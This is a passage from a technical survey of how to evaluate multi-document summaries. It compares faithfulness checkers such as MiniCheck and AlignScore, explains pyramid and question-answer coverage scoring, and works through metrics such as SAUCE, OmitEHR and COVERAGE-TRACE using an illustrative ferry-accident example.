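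The AlignScore and GPT-4 figures are identical in the two papers even though the benchmark grew in between, so the later comparison may mix results from different versions of the benchmark. The general-purpose models in the table are also old. The clearest result is the difference in cost. Checking the 2024 test set cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with the smaller MiniCheck.

Neither paper includes FEQA or QuestEval. On the older SummaC benchmark they scored 58.7% and 69.4%, below both versions of SummaC. SummaC-Conv scored highest on that benchmark but well below the simpler version on LLM-AggreFact. One possible reason is that the older benchmark allowed each metric's threshold to be tuned on every dataset, while the newer one fixes the threshold in advance.

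A checker with a good average score can still do poorly on particular kinds of material. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than chance, on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. *FISCAL* (2025) tested it on two sets of financial claims and found precision of about 86% but recall of only 46% and 39%. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini beat MiniCheck by as much as 6.6 points on three of the four LLM-AggreFact datasets made of summaries, but lost on the fourth, which covers articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

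Balanced accuracy also gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, even though most claims in modern summaries are supported. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 77% of each kind, and a set of summaries has 96 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones. It would accept about 74 of the supported claims and 1 of the unsupported ones, and report a faithfulness of 0.75 instead of 0.96. Of the 25 claims it rejected, only 3 would actually be unsupported. The checker might still rank two systems correctly, but its score would be a poor estimate of either one's faithfulness.

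### Taking the highest score over the documents

With several documents, step 5 usually follows the maximum rule:

$$\text{support}(c) = \max_{d \in D} \; s(c,d)$$

Here s(c,d) is the score for claim c against document d, and D is the set of documents. *MiniCheck* states the rule explicitly, along with the assumption behind it that each supported claim can be supported by a single document. The checker only has to fit one document at a time, and the order of the documents makes no difference, which is why Wan and colleagues recommended the rule.

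The maximum rule fails on the first sentence of Summary B, "A ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday after losing its steering." Article 1 gives the place and day but doesn't mention the steering. Article 2 reports the loss of steering but not the place or day. Because no article supports the whole sentence, a perfect scorer would give it a low score against each one, and the maximum would be low. The other two sentences contain claims that no article supports. A sentence-level check with this rule would give Summary B a faithfulness of 0/3, even though four of its six claims are supported.

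Splitting the sentence into "a ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday" and "the ferry lost its steering" solves the problem here. It doesn't help with a claim such as "The reported number of passengers in hospital rose from six to nine", which depends on comparing Articles 1 and 3. Human raters would normally accept that claim. Under the rater instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence can combine information from different parts of a text and still be faithful.

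LLM-AggreFact can't show how much damage the rule does. *MiniCheck* reports that none of its datasets required giving the checker several documents at once, and it leaves evidence spread across documents to future work. A checker could therefore score high on the benchmark while rejecting every claim that needs two documents.

The rule also accepts more errors as the number of documents grows, because an unsupported claim needs only one mistaken match to pass. If the scorer wrongly finds support in any one document with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake among n documents is

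$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With p at 2%, this is 6% for three documents, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, since articles about one event share names and phrases that could cause the same scoring errors. For ten documents the figure could be anywhere from 2%, if the scorer is wrong about the same claims every time, to 20%, if it is never wrong about the same claim twice. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but keeping the total at 2% for ten documents would mean cutting the rate per document to about 0.2%, and the scorer would reject more true claims.

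This creates a problem for experiments that vary the number of documents. If a model invents claims equally often with two documents and with ten, the maximum rule will tend to make the ten-document summaries look more faithful. The same effect could hide a real decline in faithfulness.

The alternative is to give the checker all the evidence at once. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck accepts 32,000 tokens, enough for many sets of news articles, though the verdict may then depend on the order of the articles. A compromise is to retrieve the most relevant passages from every document and combine them in one input. Guan does something similar by merging equivalent claims from different articles and checking each summary sentence against all the passages it cites. A further check tests each fact in the sentence separately, so that an unsupported clause can't pass just because another clause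 is supported.

### Errors from splitting and added context

If a program doesn't split claims finely enough, a false detail can pass because the rest of the claim is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly in its error analysis, where statements with several parts were accepted on partial evidence.

Splitting a sentence too finely can remove the part that needs checking. "The ferry ran aground because it lost its steering" contains two supported facts, but Article 2 reports only that one happened minutes before the other. A program that checks "the ferry ran aground" and "the ferry lost its steering" would accept both without testing the word "because". In *LOOMSUM* (2026), which deals with summaries of text and tables, the judge therefore checks the relation between linked facts as well as each fact, and causal wording requires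 stronger evidence. The completeness score in *DecMetrics* (2025) can detect the loss automatically. It is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the pieces together support the original claim. The two ferry facts should score low because they don't imply that one caused the other.

How finely a summary is split into claims also changes its score. Claim B1, "a ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday", could become three claims, one each about the event, the place and the day. All three are true, so the faithfulness of Summary B would rise from 4/6 (0.67) to 6/8 (0.75). Scores from two studies are comparable only if both split their summaries the same way.

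It is less clear whether splitting sentences into atomic facts improves the verdicts. *MiniCheck* compared checking whole sentences with checking each atomic fact and accepting a sentence only if all its facts passed. Splitting raised balanced accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.1 for AlignScore, but lowered it by 1.4 for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck and 3.3 for SummaC-Conv. The paper advises against splitting because it multiplies the cost by two to four. That advice suits a benchmark that needs one verdict per sentence and checks each claim against one document. For summaries of many documents, splitting also gives credit for the true part of a sentence and separates facts that come from different articles.

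Adding context to a supported claim can make it unsupported. Suppose a summary reads, "Northline's ferry ran aground on Monday. It has run the route since 1998." If the program replaces "it" with "the ferry", the claim no longer matches Article 2, where the company has run the route since 1998. Guan lists these wrong replacements as a separate type of failure and stores each rewritten claim beside the exact words it came from, so a bad rewrite can't corrupt the evidence.

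Adding correct context to a claim can lower its score under the maximum rule. "The ferry had 84 people aboard" follows from Article 1. "The Northline ferry had 84 people aboard" is also true, but no single article supports it, because Article 1 doesn't name Northline and Article 2 doesn't give the number. In the tests for *MiniCheck*, restoring context changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and did not improve any checker's average score. Most of those claims already came with a document on the right subject, whereas a program that has to search a large collection needs the context to find the evidence.

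A splitter can also wrongly extract facts from the context supplied with the text under test. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) includes the question and surrounding text only to help the model interpret the target, and forbids extracting facts from them unless the target is a bare name or phrase.

### A stress test on long documents

Most of these metrics were designed for short articles. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six of them on longer material: both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, and UniEval is a model trained to rate several qualities, including consistency. The summaries came from 260 examples of science fiction, 351 of European human rights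 judgments and 100 of computer science questions answered from several papers.

GPT-4o rewrote every summary in seven ways meant to preserve its truth. It paraphrased, simplified, shortened, replaced words with synonyms, used a less varied vocabulary, introduced logically equivalent negations, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. A reliable metric should score the original and the rewritten summary about equally. For most metrics, the researchers retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, added the neighbouring sentences, and kept the highest score. The table shows average scores on the legal summaries for four of the rewrites.

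| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

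AlignScore's score fell by 0.14 when only the wording changed, which is more than the difference between many competing summarisers. MiniCheck and UniEval were much steadier, except that their scores fell steeply on negated summaries, as they did in the other two domains.

Mujahid and colleagues count that fall as a weakness of the metrics, but the rewrites may be at fault. An entailment model flagged 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other kind of rewrite. The researchers reply that a sentence can look contradictory alone while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That reply is hard to defend for their own printed example, where the original says that data-driven neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the rewrite says that they do not. A metric should give a lower score for that sentence.

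The amount of evidence affected the scores as much as the wording did. AlignScore's average for the unchanged legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 as the window grew from one source sentence to five. MiniCheck's average rose from 0.47 to 0.60 in the same test, and reached the 0.84 in the table with the full document. On science fiction, MiniCheck's average rose from 0.19 with the five-sentence window to 0.56 with the full text. People wrote these summaries, so many of the low scores probably reflect missing evidence rather than invented claims. However, the study has no human judgements of faithfulness, so it can't show which setting was most accurate.

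Scores changed least on the computer science summaries, the only ones that drew on several documents. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that repetition across papers makes a reworded claim easier to match. Several metrics also started very low on these summaries, with AlignScore at 0.21 and BARTScore at 0.03, so they could not fall much further.

### Agreement between metrics and across domains

Metrics that measure faithfulness well should mostly rank systems similarly. *Assessing Inter-metric Correlation for Multi-document Summarization Evaluation* (Ridenour, Agrawal and Olabisi, 2022) compared 16 metrics, eight that use a reference summary and eight that use only the source. The source-based metrics correlated strongly with each other on single news articles and chat dialogues, but showed little or no correlation on sets of news articles, peer reviews and tweets. The reference-based metrics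 still correlated on those sets. The researchers think the variety of the source documents explains the difference. Correlation among the source-based metrics was weakest for peer reviews, where reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

This is a reason not to assume that a metric will perform as well on many documents as it did on single ones, but it doesn't show which metrics are bad. The study used no human ratings and only 100 examples per dataset. Its eight source-based metrics included QuestEval but none of the entailment checkers. Some of the others measure general similarity or informativeness, so there was no strong reason to expect the metrics to agree about faithfulness.

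In *Can one size fit all?*, DeLucia and Dredze (2025) found a clearer sign of bias when they ran UniEval on human-written summaries from three domains.

| Domain | Fluency | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Online conversation | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Science | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

They suggest that UniEval marks down scientific writing because it was trained on news. The fluency scores support this, since fluency doesn't depend on the sources and published scientists are unlikely to write so much worse than Reddit summarisers. The consistency score is harder to interpret. The science "summaries" are related-work sections from research papers, and the sources are only the abstracts of those papers and of the work they cite. An author who had read the full papers could easily include true details missing from the abstracts, and a correct metric would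 mark those details as unsupported.

DeLucia and Dredze also point out that when a set of documents exceeds a metric's input limit, an evaluator must either cut the documents to fit or score the summary against each one separately. Cutting can remove the evidence for a true claim, and separate scoring requires a rule for combining the scores. They leave open whether cutting the documents makes UniEval's scores too high or too low.

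## Listing the key information and scoring its inclusion

Scoring coverage requires deciding what information is key and whether the summary contains it. In the ferry example, one editor alone chose the five key content units. Another editor might have dropped the investigation and added the number of people aboard, which could have changed every summary's coverage score.

### The pyramid method

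In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the pyramid method, which bases the list on several people's choices instead of one editor's. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, set out the procedure:

1. Several people each write a reference summary of the same documents.
2. Annotators look for information that recurs across the references. Each piece becomes a content unit, no longer than a clause, with a label in the annotators' own words. They also split the remaining sentences into units.
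3. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of references that contain it.
4. Annotators look for the units in the summary under test and add up the weights of those they find.
5. They divide this total by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach.

In one of their examples, six people summarised the news that an executive named López had left General Motors for Volkswagen. All six mentioned the move, in phrases as different as "the hiring of" and "moved to VW", so that unit had a weight of 6. Three gave the date as March 1993, which became a separate unit with a weight of 3. The method is named after a pyramid because usually a few units appear in every reference, forming the top, while many appear in only one, forming the base.

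As a formula, the score is

$$\text{pyramid score} = \frac{\sum_{u \in S} w_u}{\text{Max}(X)}$$

Here w<sub>u</sub> is the weight of unit u, S is the summary, X is the number of units in S, and Max(X) is the sum of the X largest weights in the pyramid.

Suppose four journalists summarise the ferry articles. The grounding (U1) gets a weight of 4, the loss of steering (U2) 3, the passengers in hospital (U3) 2, the suspended route (U4) 2 and the investigation (U5) 1. Summary C reads: "A ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday. Passengers went to hospital. Inspectors have opened an investigation." Its three units have weights of 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. The best possible total for three units is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so its pyramid score is 7/9, or 0.78.

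This score differs from coverage as defined earlier. A summary that contained only the grounding would score a perfect 4/4, because no other single unit has a higher weight. X also includes units that appear in none of the references, which have a weight of zero. If Summary C added the ferry's departure time, its score would fall to 7/11 even though it had lost no information. Nenkova and colleagues compare the score to precision for this reason.

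They therefore defined a "modified" score, which fixes X at the average number of units in the references. The four ferry references contain 12 mentions of units, an average of three each, so X is 3 and the denominator is always 9. The table compares both versions with two simpler calculations, the share of the total weight and the share of units.

| Score | Grounding only | Summary C | Summary C plus departure time |
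|---|---|---|---|
| Original pyramid score | 4/4 = 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Modified pyramid score | 4/9 = 0.44 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Share of total weight | 4/12 = 0.33 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Share of units, unweighted | 1/5 = 0.20 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The modified score can exceed 1. A summary with all five units would score 12/9, or 1.33, though Nenkova and colleagues report that scores above 1 never occur in practice.

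They compared the two versions at the 2005 Document Understanding Conference (DUC), part of an annual series of summariser evaluations. The modified score had correlations of 0.81 and 0.90 with two assessors' overall ratings, against 0.77 and 0.86 for the original. The two scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. This may understate how much the choice between them matters, because the task called for 250-word summaries, so the test can't have included many of the short, selective summaries on which the two scores differ most.

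The result also depends on how many people write references. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries for each of three sets of about ten articles and scored summaries against pyramids of different sizes. With only one reference, the same summary could score from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, depending on who wrote the reference. They treated two summaries as equally informative if their scores differed by less than 0.06, and took pyramids of nine references as the standard. Comparisons between two summaries were wrong 35% of the time with one reference, 14% with four and 10% with five. With four or more, the worse summary never scored clearly higher. Nenkova and colleagues recommend four or five references. Teufel and van Halteren had recommended 20 to 30, but they required stable rankings even among summaries with nearly equal scores.

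### From expert units to question-answer pairs

Most later versions of the method try to make it cheaper or to define its units more precisely. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) gave each reference to two crowd workers, who extracted eight short statements each. After removing duplicates within each reference, they had about 51 statements per topic and sampled 32. They did not merge statements from different references or weight them. A fact in several references was more likely to enter the sample, perhaps more than once, so it still tended to count for more.

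On DUC 2006 data, this version's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the experts' pyramid scores, while experts' overall ratings of the same summaries had a correlation of only 0.60. On the 2005 data, both correlations were 0.81. For some difficult topics, however, the 32 sampled statements seemed to miss important information, which unfairly lowered the systems' scores.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) applied content units to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which have one reference each. Its annotators extracted about 10.5 units per reference. With a single reference, every unit has a weight of 1, so a minor detail counts as much as the main event.

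Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, automated the procedure in two stages. Lite2Pyramid keeps the human-written units, but an entailment model estimates whether the summary contains each one:

$$\text{Lite}^2\text{Pyramid} = \frac{\sum_u w_u \, p(S \Rightarrow u)}{\sum_u w_u}$$

Here p(S ⇒ u) is the estimated probability that summary S implies unit u. With a perfect entailment model, Summary C would score 7/12, which is the weight of the units it implies divided by the total weight.

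Lite3Pyramid also replaces the human-written units with automatic triplets. A program finds each verb in a reference and makes one triplet for each dependent phrase after it, consisting of whatever comes before the verb, the verb itself, and that phrase. "Northline suspended the route on Tuesday" would become "Northline suspended the route" and "Northline suspended on Tuesday". The first triplet is a good content unit but the second is misleading, and Zhang and Bansal found that triplets work least well for complicated sentences. A compromise uses triplets for the half of the sentences that a model predicts will be easiest and human-written units for the rest. On two older datasets, this lowered the correlation with human scores for individual summaries by only 0.01.

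None of these versions settles how large a unit should be. In 2023 Liu and colleagues proposed atomic content units, which are unambiguous to raters without further splitting, but conceded that a practical definition might be impossible. In *QAPyramid* (2024), Zhang, Wan and colleagues object that unit size therefore still varies between annotators, and that a summary gets no credit for a partly correct unit. In their example, the reference reports that a British firm developed a vaccine, while the summary mentions that the vaccine took 30 years to develop but doesn't name the firm. The atomic content unit "British firm developed the vaccine" counts as absent, even though the summary conveys that the vaccine was developed.

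QAPyramid uses question-answer pairs instead. For each verb in the reference, annotators write questions about who did what, when and where, along with their answers. The score is the share of these pairs that the summary contains. For example, "Northline suspended the route" might give "Who suspended something? Northline" and "What did someone suspend? The route". A summary that said the route was suspended without naming Northline would contain only the second pair.

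The references in their CNN and Daily Mail sample averaged 17 pairs, compared with 11 atomic content units. Three raters judged each pair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, close to the 0.75 that Liu and colleagues had reported. Partial credit affected the 21% of cases in which a summary contained some but not all of the pairs for a verb.

The finer units also raised the score of BART's summaries, from 0.37 with atomic content units to 0.51 on QAPyramid. GPT-4 and BRIO, a summariser fine-tuned on this kind of news, scored almost the same on QAPyramid (0.55 and 0.56), although their ROUGE-2 scores were 0.13 and 0.24.

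However, question-answer pairs give extra weight to detail. "A ferry ran aground off Kelsey Point on Monday" would produce at least three pairs, for the ferry, the place and the day, while "Inspectors opened an investigation" would produce two. A minor event described in detail can therefore count for more than a major one described briefly.

### Content units compared with whole sentences

Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, tested whether all this splitting improves on treating each sentence of a reference as one unit. They used the same entailment model to look for each type of unit and compared the results with human pyramid scores. When the aim was to compare whole systems, human-written units had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with the human scores on three datasets, and plain sentences had correlations of 0.93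 to 0.97. The differences were larger for individual summaries of the same source:

| Unit | REALSumm | PyrXSum | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written content units | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Units written by GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Automatic triplets | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Whole sentences | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Random phrases of 3 to 5 words | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

REALSumm is the 2020 CNN and Daily Mail dataset. PyrXSum contains very short BBC summaries, so checking whole sentences gives only one or two units per summary and can't show which part of a sentence is missing. On TAC 2009, using whole sentences as units worked nearly as well as using the best units.

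Nawrath and colleagues conclude that content units help most with short summaries. But TAC 2009 also has four references per topic, and the 387 words they report for it appear to be the total for all four, or about 97 words each. The number of references may explain the result as well as length does, because an important fact that appears in four reference sentences counts four times even without splitting or weighting.

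The comparison also favoured the human-written units, because they were the basis for the human scores that each metric had to match, and the entailment model had been trained on similar units. Sentences are probably enough for ranking systems, but an evaluator who wants to know what a particular summary omitted needs smaller units.

### Length penalties and focus

A recall score such as QAPyramid tends to rise with length. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a normalised version, which multiplies the score by a repetition penalty p<sub>r</sub> and a length penalty p<sub>l</sub>:

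$$p_r = 1 - \text{share of the summary that is repetition}$$

$$p_l = \exp\left(\min\left(0,\; \frac{1 - p_r\,|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

Here |s| and |r| are the lengths of the summary and the reference. The researchers set α to 6 because this made the length-adjusted score nearly independent of the amount of non-repeated text. A non-repetitive summary twice as long as its reference would keep 85% of its score. Llama-3-8B's summaries averaged 273 tokens, compared with 58 for the references, partly because the model sometimes repeated itself in a loop. The adjustment lowered its score from 0.54 to 0.40. A score of 0.40 alone doesn't show whether a model left out key facts or wrote too much.

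FFCI separates these problems by reporting focus (precision against the reference) alongside coverage. Koto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reference containing three pieces of information, A, B and C. A summary that gives A twice has good focus but bad coverage, while one that gives A, B, C, D and E has good coverage but bad focus.

Koto and colleagues surveyed 111 summarisation papers and found that "relevance" generally meant the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A summary with only A would get 0.5 on that measure, and so would one with A, B, C and six other facts. The original pyramid score also mixes focus with coverage, as its fall from 0.78 to 0.64 in the ferry example shows. Of the surveyed papers, 71 included human evaluations, of which 46 rated recall, 25 precision and 18 faithfulness.

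### What makes information important

The pyramid method treats information as important if several people chose it for their summaries. An evaluator could instead count how many of the source documents contain it, or focus on the points where the documents differ, as DiverseSumm does with its question-and-answer references.

These choices can reverse the ranking of two summaries. Summary D reads: "Reports of the number of ferry passengers taken to hospital vary from six to nine." Like Summary C, it is entirely faithful. The table gives each summary's share of the total weight.

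| Basis for importance | Units and weights | Summary C | Summary D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among references | U1: 4, U2: 3, U3: 2, U4: 2, U5: 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Repetition across articles | U1: 3, U2: 1, U3: 2, U4: 1, U5: 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Diversity of viewpoint | "six": 1, "nine": 1 | 0/2 = 0 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

(U1 counts as present in all three articles because each mentions the accident, though only Article 1 gives the place.)

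The first two approaches differ mainly in how they treat facts like the loss of steering. Only Article 2 reports it, so counting repetition would give it little weight. Three of the four journalists included it, however, because it explains the accident. Counting agreement among references can capture this judgement, though it assumes, as Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge, that the writers are equally capable. Counting repetition needs no human references, but a fact may be repeated simply because ten newspapers printed the same agency report.

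In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested how well repetition and other signals predicted which sentences in a patient's many hospital notes a doctor's summary would reflect. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sentence reflected in the summary scores higher than a randomly chosen sentence that is not, where 0.5 is chance. The number of times a sentence recurred in the notes had an AUROC of 0.506, so repetition was almost useless as a predictor. Even sentence length did better, at 0.593. This result may not apply to news, because the researchers counted recurrences of the same sentence, which in medical notes can be copied or routine text. Independent reports of an event would normally use different words.

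Counting viewpoints can reveal omissions that the other two approaches give little weight, such as an opinion found in only one article. Used alone, though, it gives too little weight to central facts. Summary D gets full marks without mentioning that the ferry ran aground.

### Reversing the entailment check

Once the content units are listed, an entailment model can check whether the summary includes each one. A faithfulness check uses the source as the premise and a claim from the summary as the hypothesis, so the model estimates p(source ⇒ claim). A coverage check instead uses the summary as the premise and a content unit as the hypothesis, so the model estimates p(summary ⇒ unit).

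The direction matters because one text can be more specific than the other. Article 3 reports that nine passengers went to hospital, which supports the claim "several passengers went to hospital". If the content unit were "nine passengers went to hospital", that claim would still be faithful, but the unit would count as missing because "several" does not imply "nine".

Because annotators mark a content unit only as present or absent, Zhang and Bansal combined the entailment model's "contradicts" and "neither" outcomes into "absent" and trained the model further on human judgements of content units. A summary that wrongly reported that Northline had kept the route open would therefore lose credit for U4 as if it had never mentioned the route. The same error would also lower its faithfulness score, so some errors affect both scores even though the checks are separate.

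Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, use entailment in both directions to score summaries of telephone conversations. For faithfulness, GPT-4o extracts facts from the summary, and an entailment model compares each one with the conversation in chunks of five lines. For coverage, GPT-4o lists the 20 most important facts in the conversation, and the entailment model compares each fact with each line of the summary:

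$$\text{SAUCE}_{\text{Coverage}} = \frac{\text{listed facts that at least one summary line implies}}{\text{all listed facts}}$$

GPT-4o doesn't list the same facts every time, so Sung and colleagues prompt it five times and join the lists. A fact that appears in all five counts five times. These counts resemble the weights in a pyramid, but they reflect agreement among one model's repeated answers instead of agreement among people. If GPT-4o consistently omits a type of information, it will likely be missing from all five lists.

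To test the scores, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian from three inputs: human translations, machine translations, and machine translations of automatic transcripts. They scored every summary against the human translation. Coverage fell by nearly half with automatic transcription and translation, while faithfulness stayed above 90%. In one Spanish conversation, coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.20 and faithfulness only from 0.94 to 0.84. With the poorer text, GPT-4o wrote more general statements, which were mostly still true but left out details. Some of the missing details had already been lost in the automatic transcript, so the fall in coverage doesn't measure GPT-4o's omissions alone.

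The high faithfulness scores call for some caution. Sung and colleagues accept a match when the entailment model's score exceeds 0.9, a threshold they chose because they considered recognising supported statements more important than rejecting unsupported ones. In a separate test on whole conversations, this threshold accepted 92.2% of supported statements but rejected only 39.7% of unsupported ones. A checker this lenient could miss a real decline in faithfulness.

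Twelve people also ranked summaries by four models, producing 132 comparisons. The coverage score had a Kendall's tau of 0.475 with their informativeness rankings and 0.203 with their accuracy rankings. The faithfulness score correlated more with the accuracy rankings (0.259) than with the informativeness rankings (0.185). The two scores therefore seem to measure different things, though the faithfulness score correlated only weakly with the accuracy rankings. The participants agreed with each other on only 60% of comparisons, so no score could have matched them all closely.

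SAUCE's line-by-line comparison can also miss information that a summary spreads over two sentences. "The ferry lost its steering. Minutes later it ran aground." implies "the ferry lost steering before it ran aground", but neither sentence implies it alone. Zhang and Bansal avoid this by using the whole summary as the premise, which is usually practical because a summary is much shorter than its sources.

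### Learning what to include from past summaries

When a language model drafts a summary in a hospital, nobody has a reference summary to compare it with, because the draft replaces the one a doctor would have written. Omissions are a serious problem in these drafts. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-generated summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements.

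The OmitEHR system separates salience (whether a sentence in the patient's notes belongs in the summary) from inclusion (whether the summary contains it). It learns salience from doctors' past summaries. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital stays with doctors' summaries of those stays, and labelled each sentence as absent from the summary (63.5%), indirectly reflected in it (30.5%) or directly stated (5.9%). A smaller model then learned to predict whether a sentence would be either indirectly reflected or directly stated.

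For a new patient, this model ranks all the sentences in the notes. An LLM judge then looks for the 100 highest-ranked ones in the draft summary:

$$\text{candidate omissions} = \text{Top}_{100}(\text{salience}) \cap \{\text{sentences absent from the summary}\}$$

The rule allows details to be omitted. If the draft mentions a condition but leaves out a measurement or date from the notes, the judge should label the sentence as indirectly reflected, and OmitEHR will not report it.

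The trained model predicted salience with an AUROC of 0.828, slightly above the 0.806 that GPT-5-mini achieved when asked to judge importance directly. Both figures measure agreement with GPT-5-mini's own labels, which matched those of two clinicians only moderately (kappas of 0.45 and 0.41, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians).

A blinded review of 25 summaries drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro gives stronger evidence. For each draft, two clinicians examined the top ten candidate omissions from OmitEHR and the top ten from a pipeline that used an LLM for both steps. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per draft from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the LLM pipeline, and both clinicians confirmed 2.84 and 0.68, respectively.

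These figures show how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many others OmitEHR missed. To find out, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient. Tests with planted facts avoid this problem because the evaluator knows in advance what a summary should contain. The clinicians also saw an LLM's explanation of each candidate's context, which may have influenced them. The review included no sentences that the drafts already covered, so it doesn't show how often clinicians wrongly confirmed omissions. Finally, if doctors' past summaries regularly left out something important, a model trained on them will learn to rank it low.

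### Changing the source to test inclusion

COVERAGE-TRACE leaves the choice of important facts to the evaluator and tests only whether a summary contains a given one. Karkehabadi and colleagues do this by changing the fact in the source and measuring how much less probable the summary becomes. They keep the summary S fixed and calculate its average log-probability per token:

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

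$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

X is the original source, X′ is the changed one, and s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>T</sub> are the tokens of the summary. Suppose an evaluator changes "Northline has suspended the route" to "Northline has extended the route". The average might fall from -1.2 to -1.9 for a summary that mentions the suspension (Δ = 0.7), but only from -1.3 to -1.35 for one that doesn't (Δ = 0.05). A small Δ therefore suggests that the summary omits the information that was changed.

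They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact and the other omitted only that fact. AUROC here is the probability that the method gives a stronger sign of omission for a summary that lacks its chosen fact than for one that contains it. The ranges cover four language models.

| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact, average of up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
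| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use replacements assigned to the wrong examples | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

Changes to the wrong passage had almost no diagnostic value, so the method does respond to the chosen fact. But it also responds to the fact's wording, because a summary that repeats the source's words becomes less probable when those words change, whatever the new words mean. For the last row, the researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning, measured how much this changed the summary's probability, and subtracted the result. This removed most of the advantage over chance, though the comparison is not exact because the adjusted figures cover 76 of the 80 pairs. Sensitivity to wording is a particular weakness for abstractive summaries,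 which may state a fact in entirely different words.

In the same test, an entailment model given the individual facts reached an AUROC of only 0.640. The pairs differed in details such as quantities, qualifications and reasons for decisions, which are harder to detect than the absence of a whole event. A coverage score based on entailment may therefore be least reliable when a summary omits such details.

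COVERAGE-TRACE was tested on extracts of up to 3,500 characters from a single source, and applying it to many documents would raise a further difficulty. In the ferry example, changing the grounding in Article 1 would leave it intact in Article 2, so a summary that mentioned it might remain almost as probable as before. An evaluator would have to find and change every mention of the fact, including paraphrases. Otherwise, the summary could seem to have omitted a fact that several articles repeat.

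## How human raters judge each measure

Researchers test the automatic scores described in the last two sections against human judgements from two different tasks. To judge faithfulness, a rater checks each sentence of the summary against the sources and may have to read all of them. To judge coverage, a rater needs only the summary and a list of content units, but someone has to make the list first.

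In the ferry example, a rater can accept "several passengers went to hospital" as soon as one article confirms it. To reject "the captain has resigned", the rater has to read all three articles, because the only evidence against the claim is that none of them mentions it. For coverage, the rater looks for "inspectors have opened an investigation" in the 31 words of Summary B, which takes about as long whether or not the claim is there.

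The DiverseSumm dataset, which has ten news articles per story, has human judgements on both measures. For faithfulness, Huang and colleagues showed raters the ten articles beside the summaries and asked them to mark each summary sentence as present if at least one article supported it. For coverage, they gave raters a set of statements and a summary and asked them to mark each statement that the summary mentioned or supported, regardless of wording.

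The faithfulness instructions tell raters to judge each sentence against the single article that best supports it, as many automatic checkers do. A rater who followed them literally would therefore also reject a true sentence that combines facts from two articles.

### Making the list for DiverseSumm

The content units in DiverseSumm are answers to questions on which the articles differ. One story, for example, has the question of why some people welcomed a slowdown in AI development. The answers include the risk of misuse by bad actors and the need for safety limits. Huang and colleagues had language models write the list and people check it:

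1. They took 400 stories from Google News, most of them from March 2023, with around 40 articles each.
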